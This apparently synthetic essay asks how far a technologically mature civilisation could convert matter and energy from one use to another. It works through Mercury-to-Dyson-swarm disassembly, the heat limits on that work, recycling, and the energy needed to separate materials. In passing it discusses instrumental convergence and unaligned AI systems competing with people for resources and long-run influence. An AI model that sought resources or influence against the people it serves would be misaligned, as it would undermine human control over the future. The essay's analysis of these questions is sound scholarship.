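# Technological maturity and whether matter and energy can be converted to any use

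## Technological maturity and the claim about resources

Technological maturity, a term from the study of humanity's long-term future, is a state in which a civilisation's productive power and control over nature are close to the greatest feasible. Some writers on that future, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hold that a civilisation in this state could turn almost any matter and energy into whatever it wanted. The claim matters in practice because people may come to rely on AI systems, called AI proxies, to gather and manage resources on their behalf, possibly well before they have agreed on what the resources are for. Whether those resources could serve whatever people choose later depends on convertibility, the degree to which a holder can turn a stock of matter and energy from one use to another.

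### Gathering first and deciding later

One reason to put off the choice is ignorance. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that people may not know, at least in concrete detail, which outcomes would be a great success for humanity, and may not even be able to imagine the best ones. If so, preserving the ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it later has option value (the worth of keeping a choice open). Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might pick a future that looked best at the time but was in fact dismal. Before humanity chooses, Bostrom would like it to have sounder judgment, better coordination, uncorrupted values, and far greater physical resources, since more resources would give it more options.

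Waiting to use resources is less simple when others want them too. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers people competing with unaligned AI systems, whose goals they do not share, for influence over the long-run future. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain that influence, a similarly sized group of people, helped by aligned AI that pursues what they want, has an analogous strategy that would bring them a similar amount of flexible influence.

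The name comes from game theory. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a sure way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same method as though moving second, and both players would win, which is impossible. Christiano's assumption is much looser than this proof, but it rests on a similar idea that people who can copy whatever works for their rivals need not lose ground to them.

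They do not yet have a final goal, so what they copy has to be flexible, meaning that it gains them resources whose use they can decide later. In the discussion under the post, Christiano contrasted a narrow instruction, such as starting a car company because car companies are said to be profitable, with the instruction to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Users might not be able to tell which resources would help them in the long run, but still want the AI to accumulate those resources. In Christiano's view, the AI would make up for this because its valuation of resources would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know about which ones are useful.

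An AI with a fixed goal has an easier task. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) describes how such a system would move resources among its parts until one more unit added as much to the goal in any part as in any other. He calls this the resource balance principle. A proxy whose owners have not settled on a goal cannot make this calculation. It has to gather things that would be useful under many goals and trust that somebody can adapt them later.

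Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, noticed that people were using the phrase "strategy-stealing assumption" in two senses. In the narrow sense, people can capture a similar amount of flexible influence. In the stronger sense, the universe and human values are also such that capturing this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. Convertibility is part of what the stronger sense adds. A group could win its full share of the asteroids and sunlight and still do badly if most of that share went to waste when the group put it to use.

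### What maturity assumes

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom counts a civilisation as technologically mature once the capabilities are available to it, whether or not it has built anything with them. A society of superintelligent machines that could quickly invent and launch self-replicating probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find) would qualify even before it launched one. The standard is what a civilisation could feasibly achieve given enough time and no catastrophe. This assumes that capability has a limit, without specifying what the limit is. For example, if the best feasible way to refine some mixed rock wastes a tenth of the energy used, a mature civilisation would also waste a tenth.

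*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) offers a conjecture about whether anyone will reach the ceiling. The technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom argues that funding and luck may affect the order of discovery but not the final set of capabilities, because a neglected route gets easier as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough.

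The conjecture could be false. Bostrom notes that a technology might be consistent with physical law but so hard to develop that it stays out of reach however long people work on it, or that people might be able to develop a technology but never do. The conjecture could also be true but its condition unmet, if research stops before the work is complete. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* (2023), a reference entry on a discussion site, extends the idea to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, whereas Bostrom restricts it to "important basic capabilities". The general ability to take matter apart and rebuild it would surely be important and basic, but a cheap method for recovering a particular alloy from one kind of wrecked machine might be neither, and then Bostrom's conjecture would not imply that anybody will ever have it.

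Bostrom recommends judging what a mature civilisation could do by a method that the engineer Eric Drexler named theoretical applied science. Researchers use computer simulation and derivation from established laws to study possible physical systems, including ones nobody can build yet. Bostrom admits that the method does not always give a clear yes or no. Still, it is hard to think of a better one for machines that do not exist.

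### The claim itself

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a paper on the motives of advanced AI, contains the clearest statement about resources. It defends an instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those help with almost anything. Acquiring resources is an example. Bostrom reasons that the value of resources depends on their possible uses, which depend on technology. With mature technology, basic resources (time, space, matter "and other forms of free energy") "could be processed to serve almost any goal". An agent could convert them into living things, build computers to run itself faster or for longer, or make backups and defences. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

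Omohundro had reached much the same view a few years before. In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that goal-seeking systems would have drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently. In a 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that having more of them helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Omohundro later wrote that such systems would try to make every joule and every atom count, since an improvement takes a one-time effort but benefits them for as long as they last. This gives an agent a motive to keep conversion losses low, but does not establish how low they can go.

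"Almost any goal" leaves room for exceptions. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, still uses the idea of technological maturity and extends it to people themselves, whose nature becomes "entirely malleable". *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post about the book, illustrates the idea with a mountain that turns into a pile of candy at the wave of a wand. The post also covers positional goods, such as first place in a contest. More matter and energy will not let several people all come first. Such exceptions limit which desires can be satisfied, but they have little bearing on whether matter can be converted from one use to another, as in the mountain example.

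### Energy, free energy and yield

The lists of basic resources combine things that survive use with things that are used up. For example, a laptop battery holds about 50 watt-hours, or 180 kilojoules. If it runs a small fan in a closed room until it is flat, the battery still has its atoms and the energy still exists, nearly all of it in the motion of the air molecules. In a room of 50 cubic metres, the air would be about 4 degrees warmer if the walls and furniture absorbed none of the heat. But the warm air will not recharge the battery. Even the best engine that physics allows, working between the room and outside air at the original temperature, would recover less than 1 per cent of the 180 kilojoules as useful work.

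The entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's visible state, has increased. The same energy can be arranged in far more ways when it is spread through a roomful of air than when it is stored in the battery's chemicals. Entropy never falls in an isolated system, so the spreading does not reverse on its own. The charged battery had plenty of free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still do useful work, but the warm room has almost none. The fan has turned most of that free energy into waste heat, which someone must carry away from where the work is done to stop the place from getting hotter.

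This is why the wording of a list of resources matters. Omohundro lists free energy, while Bostrom (2013) lists both energy and negentropy, which is how far a system's entropy lies below its maximum, and so how much more disorder the system can absorb. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), the physicists Michele Reilly and Seth Lloyd similarly count time, energy, entropy and free energy as separate physical resources for computing, and apply this accounting to electronic computers, living things, black holes and the universe as a whole. Even deleting data uses up free energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit into surroundings at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The online notebook *Physics of Computation and Information* gives this principle as the outstanding example of a physical limit on computing.

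Bostrom says that with mature technology, most factors of production become interchangeable and ultimately reducible to basic physical resources, but that the free energy available to a civilisation sets a hard limit on what it can produce. Free energy is also lost if nobody gathers it. Summarising his earlier essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom describes suns heating empty rooms while the common endowment of negentropy degrades into entropy. This is a reason to gather free energy early, but not necessarily to spend it early. The 2013 paper gives a reason to wait, which is that a civilisation that saves its free energy until the universe is older and colder might perform some computations more efficiently. The case for deciding later is therefore strongest when the proxy has captured free energy and left it unspent.

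Real proxies will have spent some of it, since they cannot gather much without building machines. We can measure what is left by the conversion yield, which is the share of a stock's original usefulness that remains after its holder has turned it to a new use. Suppose a proxy makes mining equipment out of fresh metal that would have made ten houses. If people later melt the equipment down and get nine houses, the yield is 90 per cent. The figure depends on what the new use needs. Running the fan uses up very little of the battery's usefulness to somebody who wants its lithium, but nearly all of its usefulness to somebody who wants to run a second fan.

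### Three versions of the claim

The claim that a mature civilisation can convert anything into anything could mean several very different things. For example, a proxy might turn an asteroid into mirrors for collecting sunlight, and years later its owners might decide that they want somewhere to live in space.

On the weakest reading, they can repurpose the mirrors with some loss of resources. Repurposing means turning a stock into something new, regardless of what it was before, so this reading is true even if nine-tenths of the material's usefulness is lost. A stronger reading is that they can repurpose the mirrors efficiently, using few resources relative to the stock and getting a yield close to 100 per cent. The strongest reading is that they can return the stock to the exact state it was in before anyone used it. They would have the asteroid back, with each grain in its old place and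 no lasting losses elsewhere. The battery suggests how much harder this is. Recharging a flat battery and cooling a warm room both take free energy from outside and send at least as much entropy somewhere else.

Owners can usually decide later how to use gathered material without reversing the gathering. If they want dwellings, for example, they do not need the original asteroid. They would need it back if they came to think it had been worth keeping as it was, perhaps for the record of the early solar system in its rock. A proxy that gathers the material can take that choice away from them.

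The mere possibility of repurposing is too weak to support a case for waiting. Let *p* be people's chance of picking the right use today, and *y* the yield, as a share of the stock's full usefulness, if they wait and convert it. Assume that the right choice today gets the full usefulness and the wrong one gets nothing. Choosing now is then worth *p* on average and waiting is worth *y*, so waiting is better only when *y* is greater than *p*. If the yield is 30 per cent, people with a one-in-ten chance of guessing right should wait, but people who are 80 per cent sure should choose now. The model is crude, and it overstates the advantage of waiting, because people who chose wrongly could presumably convert that stock too and recover some of its usefulness. Even so, it shows that a case for waiting needs an estimate of the yield, and that saying conversion has "some cost" is not enough.

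Competition makes the requirement stricter. An unaligned AI that knows its goal can build for it from the start and never has to convert what it builds to another use. If the yield *y* were low, people would therefore have less influence than a rival that began with the same resources. Christiano assumes they would have a similar amount, which requires *y* to be near 1, so that little is lost in repurposing.

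Bostrom's 2012 claim does not seem to give them this, at least by itself. The claim is part of an argument against the idea that a superintelligence without competitors would be content with a modest stock of resources. That argument could hold even at a yield of 1 per cent, because extra resources only have to be worth more than what it takes to get them. Bostrom thinks it would take very little, since one successful self-replicating probe could begin colonising a large part of the observable universe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the gains were "somewhat marginal". An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter for defences, or for computers to work out how best to run the planet.

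The claim is also about processing basic resources into products, whereas a proxy's owners will often start with finished mirrors, probes and computers that the proxy designed for gathering. The 2013 remark about factors of production is closer to their situation, since it implies that finished equipment can ultimately be reduced to matter and free energy. But "ultimately reducible" doesn't specify what resources the reduction would take. Bostrom accepts that this can matter, noting in the 2012 paper that agents without the technology to convert generic resources into useful infrastructure may often find that gathering more isn't worth the resources required. Better technology, which Bostrom describes as more efficient ways of transforming inputs into valued outputs, should reduce the resources needed for conversion. The size of the reduction depends on physics and engineering, and may differ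 for each part of the work.

To turn the mirrors into dwellings, the owners have to take them apart, sort the mixed materials, change some elements into others if the right ones are missing, and rebuild, perhaps by molecular manufacturing (making products by guiding molecules into place under programmed control). They also have to power the work and wait for it to finish. The losses from these six requirements multiply. If each preserved 95 per cent of the remaining usefulness, the owners would end up with about 74 per cent of what they started with. At 80 per cent each, they would end up with about 26 per cent.

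## Taking apart planets and existing structures

The owners of a stock of matter first have to take it apart. They need energy to break the chemical bonds that hold the atoms of any solid together. If the stock is a planet or a large moon, they also need energy to lift the pieces against its gravity, or the pieces will fall back. Breaking bonds takes about the same energy per kilogram whatever the size of the object, but the energy needed for lifting rises from almost none on a small asteroid to a great deal on a giant planet.

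### Energy per kilogram

The energy needed to break bonds depends on how finely the material is divided. Grinding hard rock to powder in a mine takes something like 0.05 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, because it leaves nearly all the bonds intact. *IMPACTS* (2022), a program for calculating the effects of impacts on planets and moons, uses round figures of 5 MJ per kilogram to melt silicate rock and 15 MJ to vaporise it. According to *Chemistry of the Earth's Earliest Atmosphere* (2012), heating, melting and vaporising forsterite, a common mineral in planetary mantles, takes about 1,186 kilojoules per mole, or 8.4 MJ per kilogram. Rock vapour still contains molecules, so splitting forsterite into separate atoms takes more, about 28 MJ per kilogram. Some of this energy comes back when the atoms form new bonds, if the machinery can capture it.

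Lifting material away from a body takes at least the kinetic energy the material would have at escape speed, which is *v*²/2 per kilogram for an escape speed *v*. The table uses escape speeds from Solarviews' *Sun, Planet and Satellite Data* and, for Jupiter, from UCF's *Appendix F*. The figures exclude air resistance and losses in the launching machinery.

| Body | Escape speed | Minimum lifting cost per kilogram |
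|---|---|---|
| Phobos, a small moon of Mars | 10.3 m/s | 53 J |
| Earth's Moon | 2.4 km/s | 2.8 MJ |
| Mercury | 4.3 km/s | 9.0 MJ |
| Mars | 5.0 km/s | 12.6 MJ |
| Earth | 11.2 km/s | 62.5 MJ |
| Jupiter | 60 km/s | 1,800 MJ |

Lifting rock off Phobos takes negligible energy compared with even grinding it, while lifting rock off Mercury takes about as much energy as boiling it.

These energies are for the first kilogram removed. Gravity weakens as a planet shrinks, so later kilograms take less energy to remove. The total energy needed to pull the whole body apart is its gravitational binding energy, which for a sphere of uniform density is 3*GM*²/(5*R*), where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass and *R* the radius. The average energy per kilogram is therefore three-fifths of the value at the original surface, or about 5.4 MJ for Mercury.

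### The plan for Mercury

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) contains the best-known plan for dismantling a planet. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know how soon a civilisation could power a mass launch of probes to other galaxies, and they proposed turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a large number of separate collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light.

Mercury's binding energy is 1.80 × 10³⁰ J. The Sun emits that much in 79 minutes, but a civilisation just starting out can collect only a tiny part of that output. The plan therefore uses each batch of collectors to power the launch of the next. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and assumes that a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes usable power there. A tenth of that power lifts material into space. The rest is used to break chemical bonds and reprocess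 material, or is lost. Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years, and half of Mercury's mass is suitable. Spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, that half comes to 3.92 kg per square metre, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9 kilowatts per square metre, so the panels in the first cycle supply about 3 gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes to lifting material. At 9 MJ per kilogram, this launches 34 kg every second, or 5.4 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material makes about 680 square kilometres of collectors.

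Each five-year cycle multiplies the collecting area by nearly 700. A complete swarm needs about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, which takes just under six cycles, or 29 years. This assumes each batch is ready when its cycle ends. Material launched late in a cycle would arrive after that, and allowing for the delay gives about 35 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation finished in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

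They remark that the details turn out not to matter very much, and the arithmetic bears them out for most of the inputs. If each cycle of length *τ* multiplies the area by *g*, going from a starting area *A*₀ to a final area *A* takes roughly

*τ* × ln(*A*/*A*₀) / ln *g*.

The areas and the multiplier appear only inside logarithms, so large changes in them have a small effect on the total time. Starting with a hundredth of the panels adds three and a half years. Cutting the share of power used for lifting from a tenth to a hundredth reduces *g* to 68, but the job still takes only 45 years. The cycle time matters more because it is outside the logarithms. If processing took ten years instead of five, the total would rise to about 53 years, even though each cycle would launch twice as much.

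This explains why estimates for the same project can differ so much. Robert Bradbury, whose unpublished analysis inspired the 2013 plan, had earlier estimated 11 days for Mercury. That figure depends on molecular manufacturing that can double its own mass very fast, as Bradbury (1999) explained in *SPACE*. More recent work has stayed with the slower estimate. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) describes a civilisation building a swarm out of Mercury within decades.

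### How much heat Mercury can shed

Exponential growth has to stop somewhere, and here it would probably stop well before the swarm was complete. Any energy that does not leave with the launched rock, or stay behind in new chemical bonds, becomes heat. Space is a vacuum, so a planet can lose heat only by radiating it. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a perfectly efficient radiator of area *A* at absolute temperature *T* sheds power

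*P* = *σAT*⁴, where *σ* = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W per square metre per K⁴.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post testing the plan, puts Mercury's surface area at 7.4 × 10¹³ square metres. If all the Sun's power ended up as heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. The post instead considers temperatures of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 K. Iron and rock melt at around 2,000 K. Tantalum hafnium carbide, which has the highest melting point of any material the post considers, melts at around 4,000 K.

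If the machinery makes one joule of heat for every joule of lifting, the time needed is the binding energy divided by the power that Mercury can shed. The last column instead uses the 2013 plan's split, in which a tenth of the power does the lifting and the other nine-tenths turns into heat on the planet.

| Surface temperature | Heat Mercury can shed | Time at one joule of heat per joule of lifting | Time at nine joules of heat per joule of lifting |
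|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ W | 13,600 years | 122,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ W | 850 years | 7,600 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10²¹ W | 53 years | 480 years |

At 2,000 K with the nine-to-one split, the plan would reach the limit after roughly two decades, when it had less than a millionth of the finished swarm's power. After that, adding collectors would not let it use any more power on Mercury. The total time would therefore be proportional to the heat produced per joule of lifting, a ratio that would matter little if growth stayed exponential.

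The last column is probably too pessimistic. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a factory in orbit could do the reprocessing, in which case much of the heat would never reach the planet. On the other hand, the table assumes that Mercury's surface area is fixed, but it would shrink as material was removed. At constant density, the area and the energy needed to lift each kilogram would fall in proportion, so rock would leave at a steady rate instead of speeding up. This makes every time in the table two-thirds longer, so 850 years becomes about 1,400.

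### Whether sunlight can be concentrated that far

Another objection is that nobody could get so much power to Mercury. Mirrors and lenses cannot make sunlight more intense than it is at the surface of the Sun. If they could, they could heat an object above the temperature of the Sun's surface without any input of work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Even with sunlight arriving from every direction, Mercury could receive at most about 5 × 10²¹ W, whereas a complete swarm with an efficiency of one-third would send it 1.3 × 10²⁶ W.

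Sandberg replied that the collectors would turn sunlight into electricity rather than deliver the light with mirrors. They might then send the energy as microwaves, which receivers on Mercury would turn back into electricity. Each conversion loses some energy, but Sandberg thinks the losses do not amount to orders of magnitude.

The reply seems right, because the limit applies only to light that stays light. A collector that makes electricity releases the sunlight's entropy as waste heat at the collector, far from Mercury. The second law then allows the electricity to be used in a small space. Laboratories already heat small samples well above the temperature of the Sun's surface.

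Part of the objection still holds, because losses in the receivers, motors and launchers become heat on Mercury whatever form the energy arrives in, and the planet has to radiate that heat. This is also the stricter of the two limits. A planet that absorbed sunlight at the highest intensity mirrors allow, and turned it all into heat, would be as hot as the Sun's surface, about 5,800 K, and the launchers would melt at a much lower temperature.

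The time the job takes therefore depends on how much heat the machinery makes. Bradbury (1999), in *Planetary Dismantlement*, guessed that receivers tuned to a laser beam of one colour could turn 70 to 90 per cent of it into electricity. At those efficiencies, the job would take about 94 to 360 years at 2,000 K, even if every other part worked perfectly. To finish in 31 years at that temperature, the whole chain, from receiver to launcher, would have to waste less than 4 joules for every 100 joules it put into lifting. It is doubtful that the receivers could run so hot. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* identifies them as the likely weak point, because few materials could both stay solid and work as efficient solar panels.

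### Ways round the limit

The most promising way around this problem is to use less rock. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated a collector thickness of half a millimetre of iron by dividing up the available mass, not by working out how much a collector needs. They thought the most likely structure was a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. The film for a complete swarm would weigh about 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg, a thousandth of Mercury's mass. At 2,000 K, with one joule of heat released for each joule of lifting, lifting that much would take about a year and a half. If the struts and other equipment weighed nine times as much as the film, lifting everything would take about 14 years.

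Sandberg has since come to prefer foil collectors of this sort, some light enough for the pressure of sunlight to hold them up against the Sun's gravity. They would need so little material that the largest asteroids could supply it, leaving Mercury intact. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* gives the mass of the asteroid belt as 2.39 × 10²¹ kg, about seven times the mass of the film.

Small bodies also avoid most of the heat problem. At constant density, binding energy rises with the fifth power of a body's radius but surface area only with the square, so the time needed to dismantle it at a given temperature rises with the cube. If Mercury's mass were instead in a thousand separate balls, each a tenth as wide, they would together have a hundredth of the binding energy and ten times the surface, and dismantling them would take ten months instead of 850 years. Real asteroids, however,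 are further from the Sun. Sunlight in the middle of the belt is about fifty times weaker than at Mercury, which slows the early cycles, and finished collectors have further to travel. Bradbury considered starting with the asteroids but preferred Mercury, because exponential growth benefits so much from a large initial supply of energy.

The only remaining way to take apart all of Mercury is to get the heat off the surface by another route. Bradbury expected the heat to go first into the planet itself, then into the departing cargo, and then to purpose-built radiators. The planet can't absorb much, because heat spreads only about 25 metres through solid rock in a decade. The cargo could absorb more. Heating cold rock to 2,000 K stores about 2 MJ per kilogram, so if launchers produced 0.2 joules of heat per joule of lifting, rock from near the surface could carry away nearly all of that heat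 and cool down in space. Deeper rock would help less because it is already hot.

Radiators could in principle remove the limit. Bradbury imagined growing diamond-like stalks up from the surface, with coolant flowing through them to panels at the top, and adding panels as the power increased. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests hanging heat exchangers from orbital rings, moving bands of material that circle a planet and hold up platforms above it. Nobody seems to have worked out what either structure would weigh or how much power it would need. Until somebody does, the 850 years is best read as the time for a bare planet with fairly good machinery, not as a physical minimum.

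### Recycling a swarm that already exists

People who take over from an AI proxy may face a different job, because the proxy may already have taken Mercury apart. Eugene Leitl thought that taking the planet apart was the only hard part. He wrote in *SPACE* (1999) that once the material is in space and more or less dispersed, "anything is cheap".

For energy and heat this looks correct. A collector's gravity is negligible, so lifting material away from it takes almost no energy. The collectors in the 2013 plan would have a total mass of about 1.7 × 10²³ kg. Melting them all would take less than two hours of the swarm's output, even at the 5 MJ per kilogram that *IMPACTS* uses for rock, which is a high figure for metal. Vaporising them at 15 MJ per kilogram would take five to six hours. In practice the owners would recycle a small part of the swarm at a time, since a collector in pieces produces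 no power.

The swarm would also be very good at shedding heat. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out that a civilisation must eventually radiate away the starlight it collects, whatever it uses the energy for, and that it can use separate surfaces to collect and radiate. A full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have more than 500 million times Mercury's surface area, so it could radiate the Sun's entire output at about 630 K, which is hot for electronics but far below the melting point of iron.

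Leitl's "anything" is an overstatement, though, because the collectors are not all moving in the same direction. At that distance they orbit at about 48 km/s. Bringing together two collectors whose orbits are tilted by 10 degrees to each other means changing the velocity of one by more than 8 km/s. That takes at least 35 MJ per kilogram if the collector starts from rest relative to its old orbit, nearly four times the energy needed to leave Mercury. The owners would do better to recycle each collector together with neighbours on similar orbits, or to use the pressure of sunlight to move thin collectors slowly from one orbit to another.

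Owners who want to take apart a Dyson swarm for reuse need it to be intact when they start. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that a full swarm left unguided on random orbits would start destroying itself immediately, as fragments from each collision caused more collisions. Project Dyson (2026), a group that writes about building such swarms, reports Brian Lacki's estimate that an uncontrolled swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun would last about 41,000 years. The two results presumably assume different densities of collectors. Either way, the owners would be left with high-speed debris on scattered orbits, which would be much harder to gather than whole collectors.

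Careful design can reduce the danger. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds arrangements of large reflecting discs that stay in place without active control, and suggests stacking orbits in parallel planes so that they do not cross. However, *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* warns that large swarms might be impossible to maintain for very long periods, because they need constant guidance to prevent a cascade of collisions. A swarm is therefore a good way to hold resources during a few centuries of deliberation, but over millions of years people or machines would have to keep maintaining it.

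### Which stocks are cheap to take apart

Of the things a proxy might accumulate, those already in small pieces in space, such as collectors, probes, habitats and minor asteroids, need the least energy to take apart. Even for a ball of moon rock 300 km in radius, overcoming gravity takes less than 0.1 MJ per kilogram, so almost all the energy goes into breaking chemical bonds. Equipment on a planet's surface needs little more energy if it will be reused on the same planet. Moving it into space adds the full energy of lifting it against gravity, which is moderate on the Moon and high on Earth.

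Whole planets are much harder to take apart, more because of the time required than the energy. A civilisation with a swarm could easily spare the energy the Sun gives off in 79 minutes, but it might not want to wait centuries for cooling. Giant planets are harder still. Bradbury estimated about 60 years for Saturn and 600 for Jupiter, assuming all the Sun's power was available and making no allowance for heat.

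If people gather material first and choose its use later, the initial lifting does not put them behind an unaligned AI, because an AI that wanted Mercury's metal would also have to lift it and would face the same heat limit. They fall behind only by the energy they use to take things apart a second time, which for a well-kept swarm is a few hours of its output. The exception would be a proxy that collected its material into one planet-sized heap, because its owners would then have to lift all of it again.

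## Separating mixed materials and substituting scarce ones

A dismantled machine usually yields a mixture of materials. A solar collector might combine an aluminium film, steel struts, copper wiring and circuits that contain dozens of other elements. Owners who want to build something else have to separate these materials, unless the new product can use the mixture as it is. They also need enough of each element the new product requires, or a design that does without the ones they lack.

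### The least work that separation can take

When two gases mix at constant temperature and total pressure *p*, each spreads through the whole volume, and its own pressure falls from *p* to *xp*, where *x* is its fraction of the molecules. Each gas could have done work by pushing a piston as it expanded, but in ordinary mixing it does no work. In an MIT engineering lecture, Ahmed Ghoniem calls the work that could have been done the lost work of mixing.

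Anyone who wants the pure gas back has to supply at least that much work. Imagine a membrane that lets only the wanted gas through, with a piston behind it. Slowly compressing one mole of the gas from *xp* back to *p* at a constant temperature *T* takes

*W* = *RT* ln(1/*x*),

where *R* is the gas constant. Kozo Mayumi, an economist who has written on entropy and recycling, reaches the same result from the other direction. Spreading a mole of ideal gas through *N* times its original volume raises its entropy by *R* ln *N*, and squeezing it back turns *RT* ln *N* of work into heat.

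The formula also holds for ideal liquid and solid mixtures, in which atoms attract unlike neighbours as strongly as like ones. It gives the least work needed to extract a small amount of a substance from a large amount of mixture. For example, suppose one atom in a million is copper and the mixture is at room temperature. *RT* is then about 2.5 kilojoules (kJ) per mole and ln(1,000,000) is 13.8, so the least work is about 34 kJ per mole. A mole of copper weighs 63.5 grams, so this is about 0.54 MJ per kilogram.

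Dilution has little effect on the minimum work needed to separate copper from a mixture, because that work depends on the logarithm of the copper's concentration. If only one atom in a billion were copper, the minimum would rise by half, from about 34 to 51 kJ per mole of copper. Breaking a mole of carbon–carbon bonds takes about 350 kJ, ten times the lower figure.

### Why real plants use so much more

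Mines use far more than this. Ayres (2005), in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, puts the energy needed to produce copper from ore at 50 to 100 MJ per kilogram. The ore averages about 0.9 per cent copper, and the minimum at that grade is 0.23 MJ per kilogram, so mines and smelters together use 200 to 450 times the minimum. Recycling plants are no closer to their minimum. They typically use something like 5 to 20 MJ per kilogram of copper, while fully purifying scrap that is already 90 per cent copper takes at least 0.014 MJ.

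The main reason is that the formula covers only the copper, but a real plant also uses energy on everything mixed in with it. The table shows how much rock would yield a kilogram of copper if the plant recovered all the copper in it, and how much energy it would take to grind that rock (at 0.05 MJ per kilogram) or melt it (at 5 MJ per kilogram).

| Source of the copper | Rock needed | Least work of separation | Grinding the rock | Melting the rock |
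|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ore, 0.9% copper | 110 kg | 0.23 MJ | 6 MJ | 560 MJ |
| Average crust, 60 parts per million by weight | 17 tonnes | 0.42 MJ | 830 MJ | 83,000 MJ |
| One atom in a million | 330 tonnes | 0.54 MJ | 17,000 MJ | 1.7 million MJ |

Extracting a material from average rock instead of ore less than doubles the minimum energy needed for separation, but it requires processing 150 times as much rock. Practical energy use rises roughly in proportion to 1/*x*, where *x* is the material's concentration, while the minimum rises only with ln(1/*x*).

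The choice of chemical method accounts for much less of the gap. *On Separation Efficiency*, a chemical engineering conference paper, derives an upper limit on the efficiency of a common process in which a liquid absorbs a dilute gas and then releases it. If the gas is equally soluble in both steps and the outflow still contains a fraction *y* of it, the efficiency can't exceed 2/ln(1/*y*). When *y* is one part per million, the limit is about 14 per cent, so the process needs at least about seven times the minimum energy.

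Copper is also harder to extract from ordinary rock than from ore. Copper ore contains grains of copper minerals, which grinding can free. The ores that smelters use most are sulphides, which give off heat as they react with oxygen, so the best smelters and refineries need only about 10 MJ per kilogram of copper. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms instead take the place of other elements inside silicate crystals, and a plant has to break up the crystals to reach them.

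Geologists call this jump in difficulty the mineralogical barrier. Ayres reports that crossing it would multiply the energy needed for copper by hundreds or even thousands, which fits the melting energy in the table. For lead, which makes up about 20 parts per million of crustal rock, the estimate is 400,000 MJ per kilogram of lead, compared with barely 10 MJ from ore. That is 8 MJ per kilogram of rock, more than enough to melt it.

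Ayres concludes that common rock can't be a source of these metals, even under the most optimistic forecast of energy supplies. That is reasonable for the two centuries the paper considers, but not for a civilisation with a Dyson swarm. Mines now produce about 4.5 million tonnes of lead a year. Getting that much from common rock would take about three times the energy humanity uses in a year. A complete swarm that turned a third of the Sun's light into power would supply that energy in less than 20 microseconds.

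Much of the energy could also serve other purposes, because molten rock releases its heat as it cools and the same melt contains iron, aluminium, magnesium and silicon. Refiners already obtain silver, bismuth and tellurium as by-products, because they have to remove them from lead, zinc and copper ores anyway. An AI proxy that melted rock to make collectors could likewise gather scarce metals using much less energy than the table indicates.

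### The dispute over complete recycling

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who studied the physical basis of production, did not think abundant energy would be enough. In the 1970s he proposed a "fourth law of thermodynamics", which holds that complete recycling is impossible in a closed system, meaning one that exchanges energy but not matter with its surroundings. The Earth is nearly such a system. Friction, cracking, evaporation and metal fatigue scatter its materials, and Georgescu-Roegen believed that all matter must eventually become unavailable. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, by contrast, expected people to be able to recycle almost any waste.

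Mayumi, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen, shows that the proposed law doesn't fit into thermodynamics. An ideal heat engine is a closed system, because it exchanges heat but no matter, and nothing in thermodynamics limits how many cycles it can run. The Earth resembles such an engine, with the Sun as the hot reservoir and outer space as the cold one. The gas calculation also shows that there is only one kind of entropy, so free energy can reduce the disorder of scattered matter as long as it increases the disorder of heat.

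Ayres (1999), in *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, likewise finds that the second law allows total recycling, given an outside source of free energy such as sunlight. In some cases separation needs no extra work. Lozada (2016) gives the example of a furnace in which slag (the molten waste) separates on its own from matte (the molten material that contains the metal), so the contents become more useful even though entropy rises.

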